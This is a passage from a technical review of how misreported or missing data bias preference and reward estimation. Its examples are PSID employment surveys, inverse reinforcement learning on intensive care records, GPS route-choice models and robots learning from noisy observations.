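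A larger difficulty is that the 4.0% applies only to the unemployed, meaning people who are looking for a job, while the PSID model groups them with women outside the labour force. Poterba and Summers found that only 1.2% of people outside the labour force were wrongly recorded as employed. Weighting the two groups by their numbers in the CPS gives about 1.5% for everyone without a job. The model's estimate of 6.6% is more than four times as high.

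The two surveys ask different questions, which could account for some of the difference. The CPS asks about one recent week, and the PSID about a whole year, in which a few days of paid work are enough to count. Keane and Sauer expect more mistakes in answers about a year, but say that this is speculative. *Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys* (1989), a validation study of PSID questions, compared workers' answers with the records of a large firm and found that the workers reported their earnings fairly accurately. Everyone in that sample had a job, so the study offers no evidence on how often women without one report having worked.

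The model may also count some real jobs as errors. A woman who takes a job for one year and then leaves it has the same record as a woman whose answer was wrong for one year. The model can tell them apart only by how often such records should occur under its assumed distributions. If short spells of work are more common than those distributions imply, the estimated error rate will be too high.

Keane and Sauer put the overall error rate at between 1.3% and 1.8%, depending on the model, and describe it as modest. Those figures are hard to reconcile with their separate rates for the two kinds of error. In the model with the 1.3% overall rate, 6.6% of years without work are misreported. Such years make up about 30% of the person-years, so these errors alone would give an overall rate of about 2%. Combining both kinds of error gives roughly 2.4% to 3.3% across the three models. Keane and Sauer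 do not show how they calculated the lower figures. An error rate of 3% would still be small, but it is about twice the rate they report.

The published results do not include a tipping point. The tests do not reject exogeneity with both rates at 0.25% but reject it at the fitted rates, so the result changes somewhere in between. The natural next step would be to fix the rates at the re-interview values (about 1.5% for years without work and 2.3% for working years) and rerun the tests. Anyone could try this, because Keane and Sauer made their programs and data files public.

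### What the error model assumes

Errors that persist from year to year would produce fewer false transitions than independent ones. When Keane and Sauer allowed for this, they estimated that a woman without work has a 25% chance of appearing employed if the survey recorded her as employed the year before, and a 6.4% chance otherwise. The tests still rejected exogeneity. But the data only weakly distinguish persistent misreporting from persistent circumstances. Letting errors persist improved the log-likelihood by 206 points when the decision rule had no serial correlation, but by only 13 when it did.

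Poterba and Summers encountered the same problem in the Current Population Survey. Their main correction assumes that errors in successive months are independent, and for men aged 25 to 59 it implies that a negative number of people moved from employment to outside the labour force. They then tried an extreme alternative in which a fifth of the population makes all the errors. The average correction was 72% as large as before, though they tested only this one form of dependence.

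The model also assumes that every woman has the same error rates whatever her age or family, which is a more serious assumption for this conclusion. If mothers of small children do more casual work and are less sure whether to report it, misreporting would be related to fertility, and the test might pick up a link between children and reporting instead of between children and taste. Error rates do appear to vary between groups. Poterba and Summers estimate that, among women outside the labour force, the CPS records 2.4% of those aged 20 to 24 as employed, compared with 1.1% of those aged 25 to 59, although the figure for the younger group has a standard error of one percentage point. Meyer and Mittag have since derived the bias that arises when errors are related to people's observed and unobserved characteristics. An analyst could let $c_0$ and $c_1$ vary with the number of children, but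 would then have to estimate still more parameters from the recorded answers.

Keane and Sauer argue only that readers who believe misreporting matters in such surveys should move towards the view that fertility and taste for work are related. The evidence supports this, because it shows that the earlier failure to reject exogeneity depended on treating the answers as almost free of error, an assumption the re-interviews make hard to defend. The strength of the relationship is less clear, because the published tables give the test statistics but not the estimates of $\delta_t$.

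### Later methods for dynamic models

More recent work relaxes some of these assumptions one at a time. *Identification and estimation of dynamic structural models with unobserved choices* (Hu and Xin, 2020) gives conditions under which an analyst can recover the choice probabilities even when the data do not show what people chose. The results also cover choices that the data only partly record, and hidden characteristics that persist over time. The paper uses a full dynamic discrete choice model, unlike the model of married women's work.

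Chen (2025), in *Robust Structural Estimation under Misspecified Latent-State Dynamics*, examines the assumption that changed Hyslop's results, namely that hidden influences fade at a constant rate. Chen considers every process within a chosen distance of the assumed one and finds the highest and lowest values that the target quantity could take. In an application to the working hours of New York taxi drivers, the hidden influence is a market-wide shock. A standard measure of how strongly labour supply responds to pay could differ from the original estimate by up to 77% for weekday drivers and 43% for weekend drivers. Chen also calculates a tipping point, the smallest departure from the assumed process that would push a result below a chosen threshold. This tests a modelling assumption and does not address errors in the records.

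*The Projection Solution to the Incidental Parameter Problem* (2026) uses almost the same decision rule as Hyslop but does not assume a particular distribution for lasting tastes. It derives inequalities that the parameters must satisfy, rather than a single estimate. If a person's status is missing in some year, the method places no restriction on that year's temporary influence and treats the missing status as another unknown. An analyst could apply this to doubtful answers by deleting them, though this would probably widen the range of possible parameter values. The analyst would also need to know which answers to doubt, and the PSID file does not identify them.

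## Missing clinical information in intensive care records

A hospital record can mislead even when every entry is correct, unlike the employment survey, where the errors were wrong answers. The record may omit something the doctor or nurse knew at the bedside, so an analyst who fits a reward to it may mistake a good decision for a poor one. Minimum-perturbation IRL (2026) assumes that the clinicians were right and measures how much information could be missing, whereas trajectory pruning (2024) assumes that unusual treatment was wrong and removes it from the data.

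### Why researchers fit rewards to hospital records

A computer can search past records for a better treatment policy, but only after someone has specified a reward. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) explains that this is hard in medicine because clinical outcomes have several dimensions, and because a system that learns from old records cannot safely try out new treatments, so its behaviour depends heavily on the reward. For example, a patient on a ventilator should come off it soon, but not so soon that the breathing tube has to go back in. Nobody has written down how many extra hours on the machine are worth one avoided reintubation. IRL is a way to estimate such trade-offs from what clinicians did.

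In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) applied inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. They selected 707 admissions in which ventilated patients received the sedative propofol. Each action combined a ventilator setting (on or off) with one of four levels of sedation. They used IRL to estimate the weights of the reward's seven components. Stable vital signs received a weight of 0.26 and the penalty for another hour on the ventilator 0.28, where equal weighting would have given each 0.14. Yu and colleagues concluded that doctors prioritise these two concerns.

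Yu and colleagues' test data barely support this conclusion. On 141 admissions not used for fitting, the policy based on the learned weights matched 53.9% of the clinicians' actions, and a policy based on equal weights matched 53.5%, so two quite different rewards predicted the choices about equally well. An earlier attempt with another IRL method had failed to converge, which they attribute partly to influences such as the patient's personal situation and a shortage of intensive care beds.

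Much of the information that guides clinicians is never recorded. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) cites an emergency physician who said that unrecorded factors often affect both the first antibiotic treatment and the patient's outcome. *Modeling of Usual Care* examined emergency patients with low blood pressure and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of those who received vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, 25% got them earlier than a model of usual care predicted. Most of the patients treated early had no recorded intravenous fluid beforehand. The researchers suggest that staff may have imprecisely documented treatments given in quick succession, or acted on cues missing from the record.

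Munroe, Weinstein and colleagues (2024) ran a survey experiment, reported in *Understanding How Clinicians Personalize Fluid and Vasopressor Decisions in Early Sepsis Management*, in which 550 American critical care clinicians read descriptions of hypothetical patients with randomly varied details. When the bedside examination suggested that the patient was short of fluid, 67% prescribed more, compared with 27% when it suggested fluid overload. In a database that left out the examination, these would look like similar patients who received different treatment for no apparent reason.

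### The smallest adjustment that explains the choices

In Benac and colleagues' two-treatment example, doctors choose A or B based on a blood pressure reading that the dataset omits, and 75% of patients receive B. With the scale $\sigma$ set to 1, ordinary IRL fits this split by giving B an advantage of $\ln 3$, about 1.1 units, for every patient.

Benac and colleagues ask how far the reward would have to shift from patient to patient for every decision to look near-optimal. Suppose a decision looks near-optimal when its probability is 95%, which requires the chosen treatment to have an advantage of about 2.94 units. Treatment B already has an advantage of 1.10 units, so the reward must shift by another 1.85 for patients who received B. For patients who received A, the shift must first cancel B's advantage, so it totals 4.04. The average over all patients, about 2.4 units, measures the possible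 missing information. Statisticians ask a similar question about single regression coefficients, using robustness values for omitted variables.

The general problem is

$$\min_{\{z_n\},\,\theta}\;\sum_n\|z_n\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{n,t}d\big(a_{nt},\,\pi_\theta(x_{nt},z_n)\big)\le\zeta$$

Here $x_{nt}$ is the recorded situation of patient $n$ at time $t$, $a_{nt}$ is the treatment given, and $z_n$ is the adjustment for that patient's whole stay. The function $d$ measures the mismatch between the treatment and the policy, and $\zeta$ is the mismatch the analyst will tolerate. If every $z_n$ is zero, this is ordinary IRL. A large enough $z_n$ could encode every treatment the patient received and achieve a perfect match, so the result is informative only if a much smaller adjustment is enough.

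The method has four steps:

1. Fit one shared reward $\bar r(x,a)$ to all the records, with every adjustment at zero.
2. Freeze that reward.
3. Find a small adjustment for each stay that makes its recorded treatments look near-optimal.
4. Average the sizes of the adjustments over all stays.

Each adjustment consists of local changes to the shared reward:

$$r(x,a,z_n)=\bar r(x,a)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\kappa(x,\mu_k)\,z_{n,k,a},\qquad\kappa(x,\mu_k)=\exp\left\{-\frac{\|x-\mu_k\|^2}{2w^2}\right\}$$

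The function $\kappa$ is a *kernel*, a bump with a height of 1 at its centre $\mu_k$ that fades to zero over a distance set by its width $w$. For example, one kernel might be centred on a blood pressure of 60 and normal kidney function. A positive coefficient for vasopressors on that kernel would raise the reward for giving them to this patient whenever the readings are close to those values. All stays share the same $K$ centres, which start at typical points in the data and can move during fitting, but each stay has its own coefficients. The size of an adjustment is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

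In practice, the third step replaces the strict limit $\zeta$ with a weighted sum of penalties:

$$-\sum_{n,t}\log\pi(a_{nt}\mid x_{nt},z_n)\;+\;\lambda B\;+\;\alpha\sum_n\Big(\|z_n\|_1+\sum_k\|z_{n,k}\|_2\Big)\;+\;\beta D$$

The first term rewards a close match with the recorded treatments. The penalty with weight $\alpha$ keeps the coefficients small and pushes those of unneeded kernels towards zero. $B$ measures how far the action values $Q$ depart from the equation that links them to the reward, so it discourages the policy from simply copying the treatments. $D$ measures how far the unadjusted action values have drifted since the first step, and penalising it forces any improvement to come from the adjustments. Benac and colleagues say that the size is meaningful only if $B$ and $D$ stay small, but they don't give either value in their results tables.

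The analyst also has to fix the scale of the adjustment for its size to be meaningful. If the adjustment entered the reward as $\phi z_n$, with $\phi$ free to vary, multiplying $\phi$ by a thousand and dividing $z_n$ by a thousand would leave the reward unchanged but make the adjustment look a thousand times smaller. Kernels of fixed height prevent this. The choice scale $\sigma$ matters for the same reason. In the two-treatment example, using $\sigma=0.3$ instead of 1 would reduce the average adjustment from 2.4 to 0.7 with no change in the data. Benac and colleagues use 0.3 throughout, so their adjustment sizes are not comparable with those from a study that uses another scale.

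### Three tests

Benac and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of simulation, where they knew what was missing, and on real intensive care records.

| Test | Hidden from the method | Actions matched, shared reward → adjusted | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one junction | One instruction | 67.9% → 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two junctions | One instruction for both | 59.6% → 98.4% | 1.1 |
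| Navigation, two junctions | A separate instruction for each | 59.4% → 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer treatment | One weak predictor | 93.7% → 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer treatment | Drug level and growing tissue | 91.7% → 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer treatment | Everything except time | 87.9% → 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | No recorded feature | 63.2% → 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | All except time and weak predictors | 55.2% → 90.7% | 13.56 |
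| Intensive care | Everything except time | 54.8% → 90.2% | 13.66 |

In the navigation tasks, a simulated agent crosses a square and must turn left or right at one or two junctions. The method uses only the agent's position, but the agent also has a hidden instruction about which way to turn. The percentages for these tasks cover only the actions at junctions, because the shared reward predicts almost every action elsewhere. The sizes increase with the number of hidden yes-or-no facts, or bits, from 1.2 and 1.1 for one bit to 2.7 for two. The adjustments form two groups when there are two possible instructions and four groups when there are four.

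This does not establish a fixed conversion between size and bits. An instruction that covers both junctions always means the same turn at each, so a single broad kernel that favours left could serve at both. An instruction to turn left and then right would still be one bit, but it would need opposite adjustments in two places and would probably produce a larger size.

The cancer simulator models a slow-growing brain tumour, with monthly chemotherapy decisions for up to 30 months. As features are removed, the size of the adjustments rises from 0.54 to 0.91 and then 1.65. The adjusted policy also matches slightly fewer actions each time, so a comparison at equal accuracy would probably show a steeper rise. The timing of the adjustments is also plausible. When time is the only feature, the shared reward performs poorly around months 3, 9 and 22, and the largest adjustments are near those months.

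The real data come from MIMIC-IV, the successor to the database that Yu and colleagues used. They cover 1,684 stays by patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, the clinicians gave a vasopressor, a dose of intravenous fluid, both or neither. With 14 clinical variables and time, the shared reward matches 63.2% of these actions, and adjustments with an average size of 5.63 raise this to 89.4%. With time alone, adjustments raise the match from 54.8% to 90.2%, but their average size is 13.66.

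In a control run on the intensive care data, Benac and colleagues gave the method time plus some variables that do little to help predict treatment. The size was 13.56, almost the same as with time alone. It would have fallen if it merely reflected the number of missing columns. It fell substantially only when the method received variables that help to predict treatment.

### What else the size may include

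The size of 5.63 has no clinical unit, so nobody can say whether it amounts to one missing blood test or a dozen. An analyst could give it some meaning by hiding one recorded variable at a time and measuring how much the size increases. If hiding lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, added 2 units, the analyst could compare 5.63 with that increase. The comparison would be rough because variables carry overlapping information.

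The calculation also assumes the clinicians are experts, which is a more serious problem. Suppose blood pressure is irrelevant in the two-treatment example and each doctor picks A at random a quarter of the time. The dataset and the average adjustment of 2.4 units would be the same, even though no information is missing. Repeated decisions about the same patient can help distinguish missing information from random choice. A lasting hidden condition would produce the same unusual choice repeatedly, which one adjustment can explain, whereas random choices would vary even when the recorded situation stayed the same.

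This protection is weak in the intensive care data. Time is one of the recorded variables, so the kernels can distinguish one hour from another. With 30 kernels and four actions, each stay has 120 coefficients, but the average stay has only about 59 hourly decisions. The penalties shrink many coefficients, but a model this flexible can still fit some noise.

Benac and colleagues describe no test on held-out decisions, and they report one run per experiment without error bars. Their published likelihoods also leave some doubt about which decisions they scored. A mismatched action has a probability of at most one half, so it adds at least 0.69 to the negative log-likelihood. If the shared reward missed 37% of the roughly 100,000 decisions in the dataset, the total would be at least 25,000, but they report 12,407. They must have scored fewer than half of the decisions or calculated the total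 in some other way. The 89.4% figure does not estimate how well the method would predict a new patient's treatment, because a new patient has no fitted adjustment. A suitable test would fit each adjustment to some hours of a patient's stay and predict the decisions in the other hours.

An analyst could also estimate how large an adjustment noise alone produces. The shared reward from the first step implies a probability for each treatment, so the analyst can sample artificial treatments for the same patients from these probabilities. These treatments use no information outside the recorded data, so running the remaining steps on them would give a baseline. Only the part of the adjustment above that baseline would suggest missing information.

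The database may already contain some of the missing information. In the survey by Munroe and colleagues, the amount of fluid the patient had already received influenced treatment most. After one litre, 83% of clinicians prescribed more fluid, compared with 18% after five. The hospital recorded fluid and other earlier treatments, but the 14 clinical variables in the intensive care test include none of them. Part of the 5.63 may therefore come from the analysts' choice of variables. They could easily check this by adding the fluid total and the previous hour's treatment.

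Even a correct size would not show how the missing information affects the learned reward. The shared reward does not change after the first step, so in the two-treatment example it still gives B an advantage of 1.1 units for everyone. If the target conclusion is that clinicians value B more than A, the method can show that a great deal of information may be missing, but not whether the conclusion would still hold.

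### Treating unusual decisions as mistakes

Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, also used MIMIC-IV, and Benac and Doshi-Velez are authors of both papers. This earlier work starts from the opposite assumption, that treatment far from the consensus is probably suboptimal. The data cover 4,488 patients with low blood pressure (hypotension) and 6,224 with sepsis. For each condition, the researchers grouped the patients' readings into 200 states and fitted a reward to all the records. They then scored each patient's course of treatment, or trajectory:

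$$C=\exp\left\{\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(r_{\text{sel}}(t)-r_{\text{opt}}(t)\big)\right\}$$

Here $r_{\text{sel}}(t)$ is the expected reward of the patient's next state under the treatment given, and $r_{\text{opt}}(t)$ is the expected reward under the treatment that the fitted model ranks highest. A score of 1 means that the clinicians always chose the top-ranked treatment. In the main analysis, Bovenzi and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the trajectories and fitted the reward again. The score is based only on the next state, so a treatment whose benefits take longer to appear may count as a mistake.

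Unlike minimum-perturbation IRL, this procedure shows how the reward changes. In hypotension, pruning hardly changed the 25 states with the highest rewards, and their average blood pressure moved only from 68.6 to 68.8. The 25 states with the lowest rewards became more extreme, and their average level of ALT, an enzyme that signals liver damage, rose from 400 to 813. When the researchers instead removed half of the trajectories at random, average ALT rose only from 308 to 326. The starting values of 400 and 308 both describe unpruned hypotension data, so the results vary somewhat between fits, but much less than they changed after pruning.

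How stable the top states are depends on how many trajectories the analyst removes. When Bovenzi and colleagues kept only 20% of trajectories, the average heart rate in those states rose from 77 to 103 beats a minute. For sepsis, the changes in reward showed no clear pattern, and the rewards varied widely between the first and second fits in repeated runs. No outside evidence indicates that half, or any other share, of the trajectories contains mistakes, so there is no plausible range to compare these results with.

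The study also compared patient groups and found that pruning removed similar shares of trajectories from almost all of them, except that Hispanic or Latino patients with sepsis lost more. In hypotension, the gap between actual and consensus treatment after pruning was larger for Black patients than for White patients, for patients on Medicaid than for those on Medicare, and for single patients than for married ones. The difference between Black and White patients was about 0.01 on a reward scale from −1 to 1. In sepsis, no group difference in this gap was significant. These findings need checking, because the paper's introduction reports the differences for sepsis rather than hypotension, and its summary table contradicts the text on insurance and language.

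Bovenzi and colleagues interpret the larger gap as evidence that Black patients with hypotension would benefit more from consensus treatment. The gap could also be larger if the records omit more of the clinical information relevant to treating those patients, because correct decisions would then look further from the consensus.

In the two-treatment example, pruning would remove the trajectories of all the patients who received A, because they score lowest, and of some who received B. Every remaining patient received B, so the second fit would give B an unlimited advantage. If the doctors were responding to blood pressure, the analyst would have deleted the only evidence that A helps anyone, but the deletion would be an improvement if they were choosing at random and B is better for everyone.

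Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate first model could remove relevant data. Their handling of missing readings adds to this risk. The dataset contains a normal value for each variable until a clinician first measures it. If a clinician treats a patient on suspicion before the test results arrive, the patient may therefore appear healthier in the data than they were.

Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Imitator*, also look for poor decisions, but they use clinical criteria for immediate harm rather than distance from the consensus, which avoids treating every unusual decision as an error. The criteria still rely on recorded data, so a sound treatment can look harmful if the patient was about to deteriorate for unrecorded reasons.

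Clinicians may also disagree about what they are trying to achieve. In the survey reported in *Current use of vasopressors in septic shock*, 68% of respondents preferred to guide vasopressor treatment by blood pressure and 21% by signs of organ function. A doctor from each group could treat the same patient differently without either making a mistake by their own standards. Neither minimum-perturbation IRL nor pruning allows for this, because both fit a single reward for all clinicians.

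### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Without further assumptions, records of choices cannot show whether a decision was a mistake or reflected information missing from the record. Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, proves this for decisions that rest on a prediction, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. If every recorded characteristic may affect the decision-maker's preferences, or if the unobserved outcomes could be anything, some combination of preferences and private information explains any pattern of choices.

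An analyst can test for systematic prediction mistakes if they can assume that some characteristics affect only the predicted risk and can put limits on the unobserved outcomes. Near-random assignment of cases to decision-makers can provide these limits. Using this approach, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges in New York City made systematic mistakes in predicting whether defendants would return to court. The test is harder to apply in intensive care because the treatment itself changes the outcome.

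Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied which patients doctors tested for a heart attack in 246,265 emergency visits, and found evidence of both missing information and error. Their main model lacked electrocardiograms, which doctors can see. Adding these for a subset of patients lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of them, so some apparently reckless decisions not to test had a reason. But untested patients with high predicted risk later had serious heart problems at rates well above the thresholds in clinical guidelines. Staff on some shifts also ordered tests more readily than on others, and high-risk patients who arrived during the highest-testing shifts had a death rate 2.5 percentage points lower over the following year. More testing should not have helped if doctors had skipped those tests because of accurate private information.

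Bovenzi and colleagues compared pruned and retained trajectories and found no significant difference in hospital deaths for either condition. This does not show that the unusual treatment was harmless, because clinicians may treat sicker or healthier patients differently. Comparing shifts in which clinicians give vasopressors early with shifts in which they give them late would be more informative, if which shift a patient arrives in is more or less random.

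Another approach is to show the recorded data alone to a panel of clinicians. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* provides a precedent in its experiment with 24 patient scenarios based on MIMIC-III. If the panel members agree with one another but not with the original clinician, that clinician either knew something missing from the record or made a mistake, and the case deserves a closer look. If they disagree about the same record, differences in judgement or priorities could explain much of the inconsistency without any missing information.

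Recording the information that is now missing would provide the most direct evidence. MIMIC's documentation lists discharge summaries and radiology reports among its free-text notes, but no nursing or daily progress notes, so researchers would probably have to collect bedside examination findings in a new sample of stays. They could then run minimum-perturbation IRL with and without those findings. A large fall in the average adjustment when the findings were included would support the view that the clinicians were responding to what they saw. If the adjustment hardly changed, the examination would not be the explanation, but other missing information, differing priorities and error would all remain possible.

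## Unseen and misread movements in GPS traces and camera recordings

Benac and colleagues could estimate how much bedside information might be missing from the intensive care records, but could not recover it. GPS and camera errors are easier to handle because these sensors record people's movements, although they record some positions imprecisely, misidentify some actions and miss others. An analyst who knows what errors a sensor makes can account for them when estimating the reward function.

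### Matching GPS points to roads

A city may want to know how much extra driving time people would accept to avoid left turns or small streets. It can fit a reward function over travel time, turns and road type to recorded trips. But first it has to work out which roads the drivers used, because a GPS receiver stores only coordinates and times. *Map matching* converts these into a sequence of road segments, or *links*, and the conventional approach produces one sequence per trip. *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (2026) matched each trip this way and visually compared a random subset with the original GPS points.

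Bierlaire and Frejinger (2008), in *Route choice modeling with network-free data*, argue that matching GPS traces to a road network introduces bias and that analysts should avoid it. They cite tests by other researchers in which a receiver had to be accurate to 10 metres to match points unambiguously in a city, and the best receiver achieved this for 63% of points. In a Copenhagen dataset, 90% of trips had gaps. Receivers have improved since, but Wan and Dodge, in *The challenge of proximity*, still find that matching errors are more prominent where roads lie close together. *DiffMM* (2026) adds that matching accuracy often drops significantly when map services record points less often to save storage.

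The effect on the learned reward depends on which wrong road the software picks. Newman, Chen and Bierlaire note in *Generating Probabilistic Path Observation from GPS Data for Route Choice Modeling* that some algorithms tend to match points to main roads, which would make drivers seem to like main roads more than they do. *Feature Engineering for Map Matching of Low-Sampling-Rate GPS Trajectories in Road Network* (2014) found matches in Shanghai taxi data to parallel roads and U-turns that fitted the points well but made no sense as driving. False U-turns would make drivers seem more willing to turn round than they are. Analysts of a Boston survey filled gaps in drivers' descriptions of their routes with the shortest path, which probably exaggerated the drivers' preference for short routes.

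In a constructed example, a main road and a side street run parallel, 20 metres apart, and 800 of 1,000 drivers take the main road. With $\sigma=1$, the true reward gap is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. Each trip leaves one GPS point on this stretch. The sideways error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 metres, so 15.9% of points fall nearer to the wrong road. If analysts match every point to the nearest road, they assign 705 drivers to the main road (673 who took it and 32 who took the side street), and the estimated gap falls to 0.87.

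Now suppose the software favours main roads by assigning a point to the side street only if it lies at least 15 metres from the main road. If the drivers were split evenly, this rule would put 62% of them on the main road, and the analyst would report a gap of 0.49 when the true gap is zero. With the true split of 800 to 200, the same rule gives a gap of 1.44, which is close to the truth only because the two kinds of mistake happen to offset each other.

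### Keeping every possible route

Bierlaire and Frejinger propose to keep every route that is consistent with the data. They draw an area around each piece of data, such as a 95% confidence region around a GPS point, and retain the routes that pass through all the areas in the right order. The probability of one trip's data is then a sum over routes:

$$\Pr(\text{data})=\sum_{s}\Pr(s)\sum_{p\in C(s)}\Pr(\text{data}\mid p)\,\Pr(p\mid C(s);\theta)$$

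Here $s$ is a possible pair of start and end points, $C(s)$ is the set of routes between them, and $\theta$ contains the reward weights. The last factor is the behavioural model, and $\Pr(\text{data}\mid p)$ is the error model, which Bierlaire and Frejinger call the measurement equation. The analyst fits $\theta$ by maximum likelihood, as usual.

In the two-road example, take a trip whose point lies 12 metres from the main road and 8 metres from the side street. Nearest-road matching would assign it to the side street. With a 10-metre standard deviation, each road's weight is $\exp\{-d^2/(2\times10^2)\}$, where $d$ is the distance from the point. The weights are 0.49 for the main road and 0.73 for the side street, so if $p$ is the share of drivers on the main road, this trip contributes

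$$0.49\,p+0.73\,(1-p)$$

to the likelihood. At $p=0.8$, the probability that the driver was on the main road is 73%, because the main road's popularity outweighs the small difference in distance. Over all 1,000 trips, this method recovers the true share of 80%, apart from sampling error. An analyst who knew only which road each point was nearer to would get the same answer from the flip-rate formula, with $q=0.705$ and $e=0.159$.

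Bierlaire and Frejinger had no raw GPS data, so they tested the method on long-distance trips in Switzerland that people had described by telephone. Respondents named the start, the end and up to three places in between, and the measurement equation equalled 1 if a route passed through those places and 0 otherwise. They generated 45 candidate routes for each pair of end points on a network of 39,411 links. They excluded 160 of the 940 trips because either all or none of the candidates fitted the description. The estimates from the other 780 had the expected signs, but without a comparison against conventional matching they do not show how much bias the method removes. Excluding trips that fit no candidate could also introduce bias, since trips on unusual routes are the most likely to be excluded.

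In *Estimating flexible route choice models using sparse data*, Karlström, Sundberg and Fadaei Oshyani keep map matching but correct for its effects. They simulate drivers with a trial weight, add GPS errors, match the simulated points to roads, and adjust the weight until the simulated and observed data give the same results in a simpler model. Matching mistakes then affect both datasets alike. In a test with 3,000 simulated routes and a true weight of 1, the average estimate stayed between 0.98 and 1.03 for GPS errors of up to 50 metres when the receiver recorded a point every 30 seconds. With a point every two minutes and 50-metre errors, the average rose to 1.24 and the estimates varied widely. The correction works only if the simulated errors resemble the real ones.

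### Recursive logit and incomplete trips

A city network contains far too many routes to list. *Recursive logit* avoids the list by treating a route as a series of choices, one at each junction. The situation is the link the driver is on, the action is the next link, and the trip ends at the destination. With $\sigma=1$,

$$V(k)=\log\sum_{a\in A(k)}\exp\{r(a\mid k)+V(a)\},\qquad P(a\mid k)=\exp\{r(a\mid k)+V(a)-V(k)\}$$

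where $A(k)$ is the set of links that a driver can enter from link $k$, and $V$ is zero at the destination. This is the IRL formula from the start of the report with no discounting and no uncertainty about where each turn leads. Tran and colleagues set out the formal equivalence. The main practical difference, according to *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022), is that maximum-entropy IRL computes the values by repeated updating, while recursive logit solves a set of linear equations. Writing $z_k=e^{V(k)}$ makes them linear, because $z_k=\sum_a e^{r(a\mid k)}z_a$.

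Mai, Bui and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of Recursive Route Choice Models with Incomplete Trip Observations*, use the same structure to deal with gaps. Suppose the record shows a driver on link $k$ and next on link $a$, which does not connect to it. The probability of this record is the sum over every path between the two. Let $\pi_a(k)$ be the chance that a driver on $k$ eventually reaches $a$. Then

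$$\pi_a(k)=\sum_{k'\in A(k)}P(k'\mid k)\,\pi_a(k'),\qquad \pi_a(a)=1$$

because the chance of reaching $a$ from here is the average of the chances from each possible next link. These equations are linear too, so a computer can sum over all the paths without listing any.

Solving a separate system for each gap would be slow, so Mai and colleagues combine the gaps for all trips to the same destination into a single system. The combined system computes the expected number of visits to $a$, which equals the chance of reaching $a$ only if drivers never return to a link they have left. When loops are possible but rare, the expected number is slightly higher than the chance.

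They tested the method on 1,832 car trips in Borlänge, a Swedish town whose network has 7,459 links. The reward depended on travel time, left turns, U-turns and the number of links. They deleted each link between the origin and destination of these complete trips with a fixed probability, from 10% to 90%, and created ten datasets at each level. They then compared three estimators. The first ignores the gaps and uses only connected links. The second, expectation-maximisation (EM), fills each gap with five sampled paths, refits the reward and repeats. The third uses the combined equations. They scored each estimator by how well its fitted weights explained the original, complete trips.

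| Treatment of gaps | Log-likelihood lost, recursive logit | Log-likelihood lost, nested version | Running time in seconds, recursive logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.4 → 3.2 → 32.9 | 200 → 521 → 522 | 190 → 159 → 146 |
| Filled with sampled paths | 0.9 → 3.5 → 23.3 | 131 → 506 → 665 | 337 → 1,061 → 1,825 |
| Summed exactly | 0.2 → 1.2 → 6.8 | 96 → 366 → 497 | 597 → 512 → 629 |

The three figures in each cell are averages with 10%, 50% and 90% of links removed. For ordinary recursive logit, the losses are small until most links are removed. Mai and colleagues do not publish the fitted weights, so we can only judge indirectly, from the losses, how far the weights on travel time and left turns moved. With four weights, a 95% confidence region around the complete-data estimates contains every set of weights that loses less than about 4.7 points. On average, the exact method's loss stays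 within that limit with 80% of links removed, while the loss from ignoring the gaps exceeds it at 60%.

The nested version lets the choice scale $\sigma$ vary across the network. Its losses are hard to explain by missing information alone. An exact likelihood should lose little when only a tenth of the links are missing, yet it loses 96 points. The search may often have stopped at poor values, because this model's likelihood can have several peaks. With half the links removed and the gaps ignored, the nested version explains the complete trips worse than the simpler model.

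The experiment also deleted links at random, whereas real receivers lose their signal in tunnels and between tall buildings. A gap in a real trace is therefore evidence that the driver took a road with poor reception, and a method that ignores this will underestimate how often drivers use such roads. Including each road's chance of losing the signal in the error model corrects for this. *Estimation of a recursive link-based logit model and link flows* (van Oijen, Daamen and Hoogendoorn, 2020) addresses a related problem for pedestrians, where Wi-Fi or Bluetooth sensors detect only some of the people who pass.

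### Robots that learn from a partial view

A robot that learns by watching someone also has to infer what it could not see. Let $\tau$ be a complete sequence of situations and actions, and $o_t$ what the robot's sensors report at time $t$. The probability of each sequence is

$$\Pr(\tau\mid o)\;\propto\;\Pr(\tau;\theta)\prod_t O(o_t\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $O$ is the *sensor model*, the probability of each reading given what really happened. For a missing reading, the robot sums over everything the sensor could have reported.

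Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, applied this to a small wheeled robot that hides in a room while another patrols the hallway. The hidden robot must learn the patrol routine and reach a goal without being seen. It can see the patroller only some of the time but can always hear it, and the loudness falls with the square of the distance. The method starts from a guess at the patroller's reward and works out how probable each patrol sequence is, given the sights and sounds. It averages the reward's features, such as how often the patroller turned round, over those sequences, then refits the reward to the averages and repeats. Because there are too many sequences to list, the method uses a sample.

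Shahryari and Doshi compared averaging with a method that picks the single most likely situation and action at each moment, much as map matching picks one road. In physical trials limited to 30 minutes, the robot succeeded in 7 of 10 runs with averaging, 4 of 10 with the single best guess and 1 of 10 when it moved at a random time. The advantage over the single best guess could be luck. If the two methods were equally good, averaging would get at least seven of their eleven successes about 18% of the time. Averaging also did better than the single best guess in simulations as Shahryari and Doshi added noise.

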